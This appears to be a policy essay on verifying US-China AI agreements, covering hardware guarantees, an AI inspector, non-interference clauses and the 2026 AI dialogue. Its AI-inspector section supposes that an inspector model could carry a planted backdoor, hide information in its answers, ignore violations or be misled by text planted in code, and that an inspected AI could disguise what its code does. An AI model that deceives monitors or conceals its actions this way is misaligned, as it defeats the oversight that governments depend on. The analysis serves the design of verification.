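The watched state worries that a monitoring device contains a hidden way to spy on it or switch off its chips, and the watching state worries that its rival has rigged the device to give false reports. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how both could accept a checking processor attached to every advanced AI chip. It cites the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Because of that suspicion, a government may refuse any design that came from one side.

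One proposed solution is to use two processors with identical specifications, one from each bloc, and shut the device down if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then exploit a back door in its own processor without the mismatch revealing it. Another is for each bloc to build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, so that each has a strong incentive to make the casing secure.

Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 rigged devices. The chance rises above 99 percent if 5,000 are rigged. Sampling therefore works well against a large secret training run but badly against theft, because one rigged device may be enough to smuggle out a model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1 percent chance of picking it.

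None of this is ready. Mayhew and colleagues call the warhead systems "somewhat mature", but no treaty has used one. For AI, Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about the computing inside datacentres but could do so after about five years of serious effort, which means about 2030 even if governments had begun at once. Their scheme combines simple monitoring hardware in ordinary datacentres with a special datacentre, inspected by both sides, that could take in sensitive records and release only agreed results.

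### An AI inspector

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI systems to inspect code on site when a simple device cannot answer the question. To judge whether AI systems are running a laboratory's research, for example, an inspector would have to read a great deal of code and correspondence. A human inspector would remember what they read, but an AI system could read it on a sealed computer inside the laboratory and report a single answer. Both sides could then watch technicians destroy the computer's memory.

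That is an advantage over people, but it is unclear whose model the two governments would use. China would suspect an American model of hiding information in its answers, and the United States would suspect a Chinese one of ignoring violations in China. The natural compromise would be an openly published model that both had examined, but they could miss a hidden fault like the one created by the 250 planted documents. A published model might also be weaker than the system it was inspecting, and that system could have written some of the code and disguised what the code did.

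Using one processor from each bloc does not help here. Two processors that follow the same specification should agree on every output, so any difference indicates a problem, but two AI models may reach different conclusions from the same files even if neither has been tampered with. If a finding of guilt required both models to agree, the watched state could use its model to block the finding. If it required only one, the watching state could use its own model to support any accusation it wanted to make.

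The watched state would also control what the inspector read. It could leave out important files or plant text in the code to mislead the model. The state would also have to limit the inspector to reading. Few governments would accept a software barrier for that after July 2026, so the inspector's computer would need to have no physical connection to the rest of the laboratory.

In an older proposal, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that inspectors of machines such as military drones check only agreed "verification zones", for example the part that releases weapons. A datacentre has no part that is so separate. The closest is the software that assigns jobs to chips. Inspecting it might show how much computing went to research without showing what the research was.

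The biggest difficulty may be that the inspector gives only a single answer. If it reported a violation, the watching government would have to decide whether to sabotage a nuclear power's most valuable project without knowing why the machine had reached that verdict. The government's generals and allies would ask for reasons, but those would be in the code and messages that the inspector was supposed to keep secret. The verdict alone might justify a closer inspection or a diplomatic complaint, but it is hard to imagine it justifying an attack.

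### Images, networks and inspections

| Method | Use so far | Value for AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Limited resolution | Open Skies flights | Very little, because it spoils the count and leaves the location visible |
| Delayed release | Open Skies flights, mildly | Protects only temporary weaknesses |
| Restricted purpose | Open Skies flights | A promise that outsiders cannot check |
| Separate institution | Test-ban network, nuclear inspections | Useful mainly to states without satellites |
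| Shared data | Open Skies flights, test-ban network | Shows the watched state what others know, but informs more possible attackers |
| Yes-or-no device | Research and trials only | Good for limits on chips or computing, perhaps by 2030 |
| AI inspector | None | Might suit a ban on recursion, if both sides trusted it |

None of the listed methods can prevent remote images collected for monitoring from also being used for targeting. The watched state can do more by itself. It can build its AI datacentres away from military sites, as Harack and colleagues advise, so that photographs of them reveal nothing else of value. The United States could also keep wiring plans and blueprints out of the permit files it puts online, while leaving the building and its cooling equipment in view. This would not hide where to aim, which rivals already know.

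When monitoring relies on covert access to a network, the only real way to separate it from targeting is to replace the intrusion with a feed that the owner provides. Nuclear plants and other sensitive sites already use one-way links, which physically let data out but not in. A laboratory could use one to send its computing records to foreign monitors, who could not use the link for sabotage. But the monitors would need proof that the records were genuine, and their intelligence service would be tempted to keep its covert access to check them.

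Separating monitoring from targeting works best for inspections, where the two sides can agree on what to measure and build the equipment together. A count of chips and a sealed record of their total use would reveal a datacentre's size without exposing its weaknesses. Inspections also require the most cooperation from the watched state, which has to open its buildings and attach a rival's devices to its most valuable machines.

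Nearly every method of separating monitoring from targeting needs the watched state's consent, which American satellites never needed to photograph Soviet silos. A government can withdraw that consent when relations are bad and monitoring matters most, as Russia did with Open Skies. Daley adds that bargaining over access can worsen the fear of spying. A state with that fear offers less access, which leaves its rival less certain, so the rival demands more. In 1963 the superpowers could not agree whether three inspections a year or seven would be enough for a complete test ban, and signed a treaty that left out underground tests.

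Consent will be hardest to get from whichever state is ahead in AI. As Daley notes, a leader that expects its advantage to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring that would help the others catch up, however well the devices protect its secrets. A state that is behind may welcome any warning of what its rival is doing.

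## Does AI monitoring need explicit protection?

If a state refuses inspections, its rivals will keep watching it through satellites, intercepted signals and hacked computers. They do this now without permission or any promise that the state will leave their equipment alone. A non-interference clause for AI is worth negotiating only if it adds something to the tolerance governments already show for each other's spying.

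### The case for leaving it unsaid

Moscow left American spy satellites alone for about ten years before any treaty required it to, so toleration does not depend on one. Arnold's article in AI Frontiers describes a wider tacit understanding in which each superpower gave the other's spying some leeway. He leaves open whether the United States and China would accept each other's espionage to keep MAIM stable, and adds that botched spy missions almost led to dangerous escalation even in the Cold War.

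Governments still give each other some of this leeway. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had copied the records of more than 21 million people from the federal personnel agency. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said you had to "kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and that the United States would have done the same. The United States did not treat the theft as an attack, but it did remove the hackers from the agency's network, which a non-interference clause that covered hacking would have prohibited.

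A government would find that very hard to sign, because it would be telling its own AI companies that it had agreed to let a rival read their messages, and a legislature would have to approve. The political climate in late 2026 was especially bad. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Washington was preoccupied with allegations of Chinese spying around the chipmaker Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry called "groundless".

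A written rule may also reveal what it protects. Naming a satellite in a treaty gives little away, because anyone with a good telescope can follow it. But a hacked router is useful only while its owner doesn't know about the hack, and an intelligence agency would want to keep the location of the datacentre that analyses its images secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how to check research bans, acknowledges that even academic work on verification could help evaders. An official list of protected systems would help them much more than academic work does.

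But a tacit rule needs a boundary that both sides can see without discussing it. Satellites had one because they flew above national airspace, while the U-2 flew inside it. Computer networks have no such obvious boundary, because the same intrusion can be used to watch a project, copy its work or sabotage it. Two governments that never discuss the matter may have different ideas of what they are tolerating.

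### How the law treats peacetime spying

No treaty bans or permits peacetime espionage in general. Nearly every government punishes foreign spies under its own criminal law while sending its own spies abroad. Lawyers who consider spying lawful cite this practice and the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, which they read as allowing states to do whatever international law does not prohibit. Others argue that secretly sending an agent into another country violates that country's sovereignty, whatever the agent does there. Lawyers on both sides have few objections to photographing a country from orbit.

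Hacking from abroad is harder to classify because nobody crosses the border. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method may be. Most of the experts thought that an agent who entered a country to plug a device into a computer would violate its sovereignty. The group could not agree on whether a hacker who copied files from another continent would also violate it.

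Governments also disagree about how sovereignty applies to cyber operations. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said he was not persuaded that a specific rule of sovereignty applied to them beyond the existing ban on coercive intervention. France took nearly the opposite position in 2019, and the African Union declared in 2024 that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state's territory was unlawful. A clause that copied the 1972 condition about "generally recognized principles of international law" would therefore cover satellites, but states would still dispute whether it covered hacking.

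The watched state is also free to defend itself. It can arrest the spy, repair the software flaw or leave false documents for the intruder to find. It has less freedom against a satellite, even without an NTM clause, because destroying one would probably be an unlawful use of force. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a state to consult others before doing something in space that it expects to interfere harmfully with their peaceful activities. The law is less clear on brief dazzling and jamming, and the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies, leave governments wide freedom with military radio. An explicit promise would therefore add the most protection against interference that does no lasting damage, and against attacks on the computers that process the images.

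Washington and Beijing once distinguished between types of espionage by their purpose. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not mention spying for national security, which both continued. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The distinction would be even harder to apply to AI, because a government that copied a laboratory's model to find out how close the laboratory was to recursive self-improvement would break the promise only if it passed the same file to one of its own companies.

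### What a rule would reveal

A rule against interference can help the monitoring state even if some states break it, because interference then becomes stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government sees a 5 percent chance that a rival is violating an agreed AI limit. Without the rule, 60 percent of compliant states and 90 percent of violators interfere with the monitoring. The compliant states do so because they have ordinary secrets to protect and nothing to lose. With the rule, only 5 percent of compliant states and 50 percent of violators interfere.

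The table applies these shares to 2,000 rivals, 100 of which are violators. The last row uses the detection rates from the earlier example, in which monitors catch 80 percent of violators without interference and 40 percent when a rival interferes.

| | Without a rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant states that interfere | 1,140 of 1,900 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Violators that interfere | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
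| Chance of a violation, given interference | 7% | 35% |
| Chance of a violation, given none | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Violators that the monitors detect | 44 | 60 |

Without a rule, the government learns almost nothing from interference, because innocent states interfere too. A rule stops most innocent states from interfering, so any interference that remains is more suspicious. It also exposes more violators to working sensors.

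Even so, about two-thirds of the states that interfered under the rule would be innocent. Interference alone would therefore be a good reason to complain or ask for an inspection, but a poor reason to attack. If the damaged sensors also raised an alarm, the chance of a violation would rise to about 68 percent, compared with about a quarter without the rule.

The result depends mostly on how many innocent states keep interfering. If 30 percent of them still interfered under the rule, interference would raise suspicion to only 8 percent, hardly more than with no rule. A vague or overambitious clause could easily leave the share that high. For example, every competent laboratory would violate a clause that counted repairing a software flaw as interference.

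Accidents also weaken the signal. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases where nobody interferes, a failed sensor or a stray AI agent creates the appearance of interference. The chance of a violation after apparent interference then falls from 35 percent to about 17 percent. Violators could weaken the signal more by choosing methods that the victim won't notice, such as corrupting an analysis model. If four-fifths of their interference were invisible, the chance of a violation after visible interference would be less than 10 percent, and monitors who saw no interference would be falsely reassured.

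A state's good conduct now may be little evidence of what it will do later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise is a way of "tying hands" because breaking it would bring penalties, but they doubt these would be large enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a reputation for bad faith does less harm once other states can no longer retaliate. A government with aggressive plans could keep its promises until it had overwhelming power, and new leaders or opportunities could lead a government to form such plans later.

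The same reasoning applies to a non-interference clause. A violator might leave the satellites alone for years and blind them in the last month before a breakthrough. The interference would be very informative, but there might be no time to act on it. Patell and Guest are more hopeful where an adversary is unsure of both the danger and the other side's intentions, because a modest gain in confidence may be enough to prevent an attack.

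None of these shares is based on data. The nearest thing to evidence is a complaint under the 1972 text that led American crews to give up their silo shelters, even though the crews had nothing illegal to hide.

### Protecting a job instead of a machine

The 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war partly addresses the fear that a list of protected systems would expose secret ones. Article 3 requires each superpower to report signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or "related communications facilities", without naming individual systems.

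The article defines what it covers by function rather than by equipment, so it applies to a radar, a satellite or the telephone line between them, and would apply to a warning system invented after 1971. The duty falls on the victim of interference, who does not have to know or say who was responsible. The article does not forbid interference. It is meant to get governments talking before one that has lost its warning assumes the worst.

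An AI version would oblige a government to tell its rival if it suddenly lost the ability to monitor the rival's datacentres. The rival could then deny responsibility, help to look for a cause or show the sites in some other way. But the government would also be revealing that it could not see the sites, which would help a rival that was cheating. Governments accepted that risk for missile warning because they feared a war could start within minutes. The loss of AI monitoring is usually less urgent, so they might prefer to keep quiet and repair the system.

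A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to a ban. It required their armed forces, when operating near each other, not to interfere with the other side's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. It defined interference as hampering, interrupting or limiting the systems that carry signals and information. The NTM clauses have no such definition, and the 1989 wording would fit an attack on an analysis computer better than anything in the 1972 text.

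The closest model in cyberspace is a norm that experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations in 2015. Under it, states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised cyber emergency response teams, which help to contain attacks and repair the damage, and should not use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. The norm is voluntary, though the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by it.

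Both halves matter because the teams deserve protection only while they do not attack anyone, much as a military hospital is protected under the Geneva Conventions until somebody uses it to harm the enemy. The word "authorised" lets a government choose which teams to put forward instead of listing every office that handles cybersecurity.

A state could designate an AI monitoring centre in the same way and promise that it would take no part in sabotage. Rivals would find this difficult to believe if the centre used the same software as the military's targeting staff or sent them its results. An emergency team has little use for a list of targets, but the purpose of monitoring under MAIM is to know when to attack. The government would have to give the centre its own staff and computers, and rivals would still have to trust that it was not helping with sabotage.

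### A draft treaty that protects hacking

The fullest attempt to write an NTM clause for AI is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty would ban superintelligence, restrict research and put every cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents under international monitoring. Satellites can identify datacentres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, some 600 times the draft's limit. The drafters concede that NTM would not be enough to detect every dangerous violation.

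This helps to explain why they define NTM broadly. Under Article II, NTM includes "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities" that parties use for verification. Article X repeats the core of the 1972 text on lawful use, interference and deliberate concealment.

The old wording has very different effects once the definition includes hacking. If a Chinese laboratory found American spyware on its servers, it apparently could not remove the spyware if it was lawful and there for verification. Governments disagree about whether such spyware is lawful. The article would probably not protect it on the French view but might on the British view, so two parties could sign the article and disagree about every hacked computer.

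The draft also leaves out the 1972 sentence that exempted current construction practices, and has nothing like the INF Treaty's exemption for normal operations. A laboratory that encrypts its files is deliberately concealing them and impeding any foreign hacker trying to verify the ban, so a party could accuse any well-protected company of a violation. The drafters surely did not intend this, since elsewhere they take care to protect commercial and state secrets. They say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration.

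Article X also protects whistleblowers who give credible evidence of a violation in good faith, either to the new International Superintelligence Agency or directly to another party. China, for example, would have promised not to imprison a Chinese engineer who took such evidence straight to the American government. The article would also void secrecy agreements that forbade the disclosure. The Cold War treaties did not protect human sources, and a government may well find protecting whistleblowers harder to accept than spyware.

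Complaints are handled much faster than in SALT. A party accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the other side can turn to a 15-member council, which can send inspectors by majority vote. The host then has 24 hours to let them in.

Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort when there is credible evidence of a forbidden AI project, and the other parties may not retaliate. Violations of Article X, such as interfering with a satellite, are not on the list that triggers this right. Interference would therefore lead to a complaint and perhaps an inspection, but not directly to an attack, although the council may recommend Protective Actions after finding any violation of the treaty. This is roughly the right response to interference that raises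 suspicion to 35 percent.

The combination with Article X is still dangerous. A party would have to leave a rival's spyware alone while it was used for monitoring, but the rival could lawfully use the same spyware for sabotage once it believed it had credible evidence. Few governments would accept spyware in their own laboratories on those terms. The council reviews each attack only after the damage has occurred.

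A reworded version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), keeps a duty to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against such development in states outside the agreement. It would not protect those states' own monitoring. The clause would not apply between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, if either stayed out.

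Most of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely less on intrusion. However, their comparison concentrates on ways to detect and stop violations, which is a separate question from whether states should promise to leave the detectors alone. That question matters because planners have determined opponents in mind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on subverting verification. A promise would not restrain a government that determined, but it would make the discovery of such an effort evidence of bad faith.

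### What a clause would have to settle

A workable clause would be narrower than the one in the draft treaty and more detailed than the 1972 clause. The last column of the table shows one possible version.

| Question | ABM Treaty (1972) | Draft treaty (2025) | A narrower AI clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit to be verified | Missile defences | Small chip clusters, training runs and research | Chips and power at large datacentres |
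| Protected means | Undefined | Satellites, aircraft, signals collection, hacking | Satellites, their radio links, designated analysis centres |
| Excluded means | Whatever breaks international law | The same | Hacking, recruited agents, flights in national airspace |
| Concealment | Banned if deliberate, current practices exempt | Banned if deliberate, no exemption | Hiding buildings, power or chips banned; protecting weights and code allowed |
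| Complaints | Private commission, no deadline | Answer within five days, then a council | Private commission, answer within days |

Negotiators have to agree on the limit first, because it determines which means of monitoring need protection. A clause protecting satellites would help verify a cap on the number of chips at one site, but it would do little to help verify a ban on recursion.

Excluding hacking from the clause would not make it illegal, and the two governments would go on hacking each other and removing each other's hackers from their systems, as they do now. The exclusion would let a laboratory repair its software without breaking a promise, which would keep the share of innocent states that interfere low enough for interference to work as a signal. The drawback is that the clause would not protect hacking, the source most likely to reveal a recursion.

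Each state could designate one or two analysis centres that, like embassies, would have a known address and a special status. Its other computers could stay secret, but the clause would not protect them. A rival could attack ordinary intelligence work run on those computers without breaking the clause, but it could no longer cripple the monitoring and claim not to have known what it was hitting. The state would have to keep sabotage planners out of its centres, as the 2015 norm requires for emergency teams.

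The text also needs to cover companies, because they own many of the satellites and most of the models. The simplest rule would protect commercial images and software while a government was using them to verify the limit. Each government would also have to stop any interference it knew of by companies and AI agents under its jurisdiction. The commission could hear cases of unintended interference, where the 1971 duty to give notice would be useful.

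Governments would also have to decide how the protection ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which treats START I as perhaps the closest precedent for such an agreement, notes that a party could withdraw from that treaty on six months' notice. Six months was short compared with the time needed to build a missile force, but it could be long enough for much of a recursion. A state might withdraw to start one, and its rival would lose the protection for its satellites when it most needed them. The promise not to interfere could instead outlast the limit on AI by a year or two, though a state bent on superintelligence might ignore it anyway.

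### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but through trade officials. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the first AI dialogue had taken place during economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who arranged the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, leads the American side, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. By contrast, the commission that handled SALT complaints had military and intelligence experts on both sides. An NTM clause would need the agreement of the people who run the satellites, and there is no public sign that they are taking part in the AI dialogue.

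The two governments made the dialogue official during Xi's visit to Washington that month and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

Nobody has published what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to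 compare how they test advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not mention this.

Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (relayed by Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

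VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Satellites cannot show whether an officer or a program approved an order. NTM therefore cannot verify the most specific AI commitment between the two countries, and a non-interference clause would have no monitoring to protect.

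China has also long been wary of other countries' monitoring. When it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, it declared that it accepted verification under the treaty but opposed the abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty. Its 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security called on states to oppose mass surveillance of other states. These statements are partly for show, since China itself spies extensively, but they would make it embarrassing for China to sign a text like the draft treaty's Article X.

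China and the United States have each supported some protection for satellites while opposing the other's version. In 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty, revised in 2014, that would ban weapons in space and the use of force against other members' space objects. The United States rejected it, largely because nobody could verify it and it did not stop states from building anti-satellite missiles on the ground. In 2022, China voted against an American-backed UN resolution that called for an end to destructive tests of such missiles. China has more reason to want protection than it did in 2008, because it now has hundreds of intelligence satellites of its own.

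Chip controls may be the larger obstacle. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas datacentres. An American satellite that measures the cooling equipment at a Chinese datacentre could help verify an agreed limit, but it could also help show that the owner had obtained forbidden chips. If Beijing promised not to interfere with such satellites, it would also be promising not to interfere with the enforcement of chip controls against China. It would probably ask for looser controls in return, but Bessent maintains that American laboratories must keep their lead.

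Trump's position is unclear. He reportedly said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, but at the Shenzhen summit he also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Given that opposition, it would be difficult to persuade him to accept a limit on the size of datacentres, and without a limit the clause has no purpose.

A duty to report suspected interference looks much more attainable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) observes that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements that experts could check against objective standards, and that nothing comparable yet exists for the behaviour of AI systems. It suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control, and points to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without imposing limits. The incident channel is such a measure.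 Washington and Beijing could agree that a reportable incident includes the unexplained loss of a satellite sensor or of the software that analyses its images. Neither would have to admit to spying on AI laboratories, list its equipment or accept limits on its datacentres. The channel still lacks a definition of an incident, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
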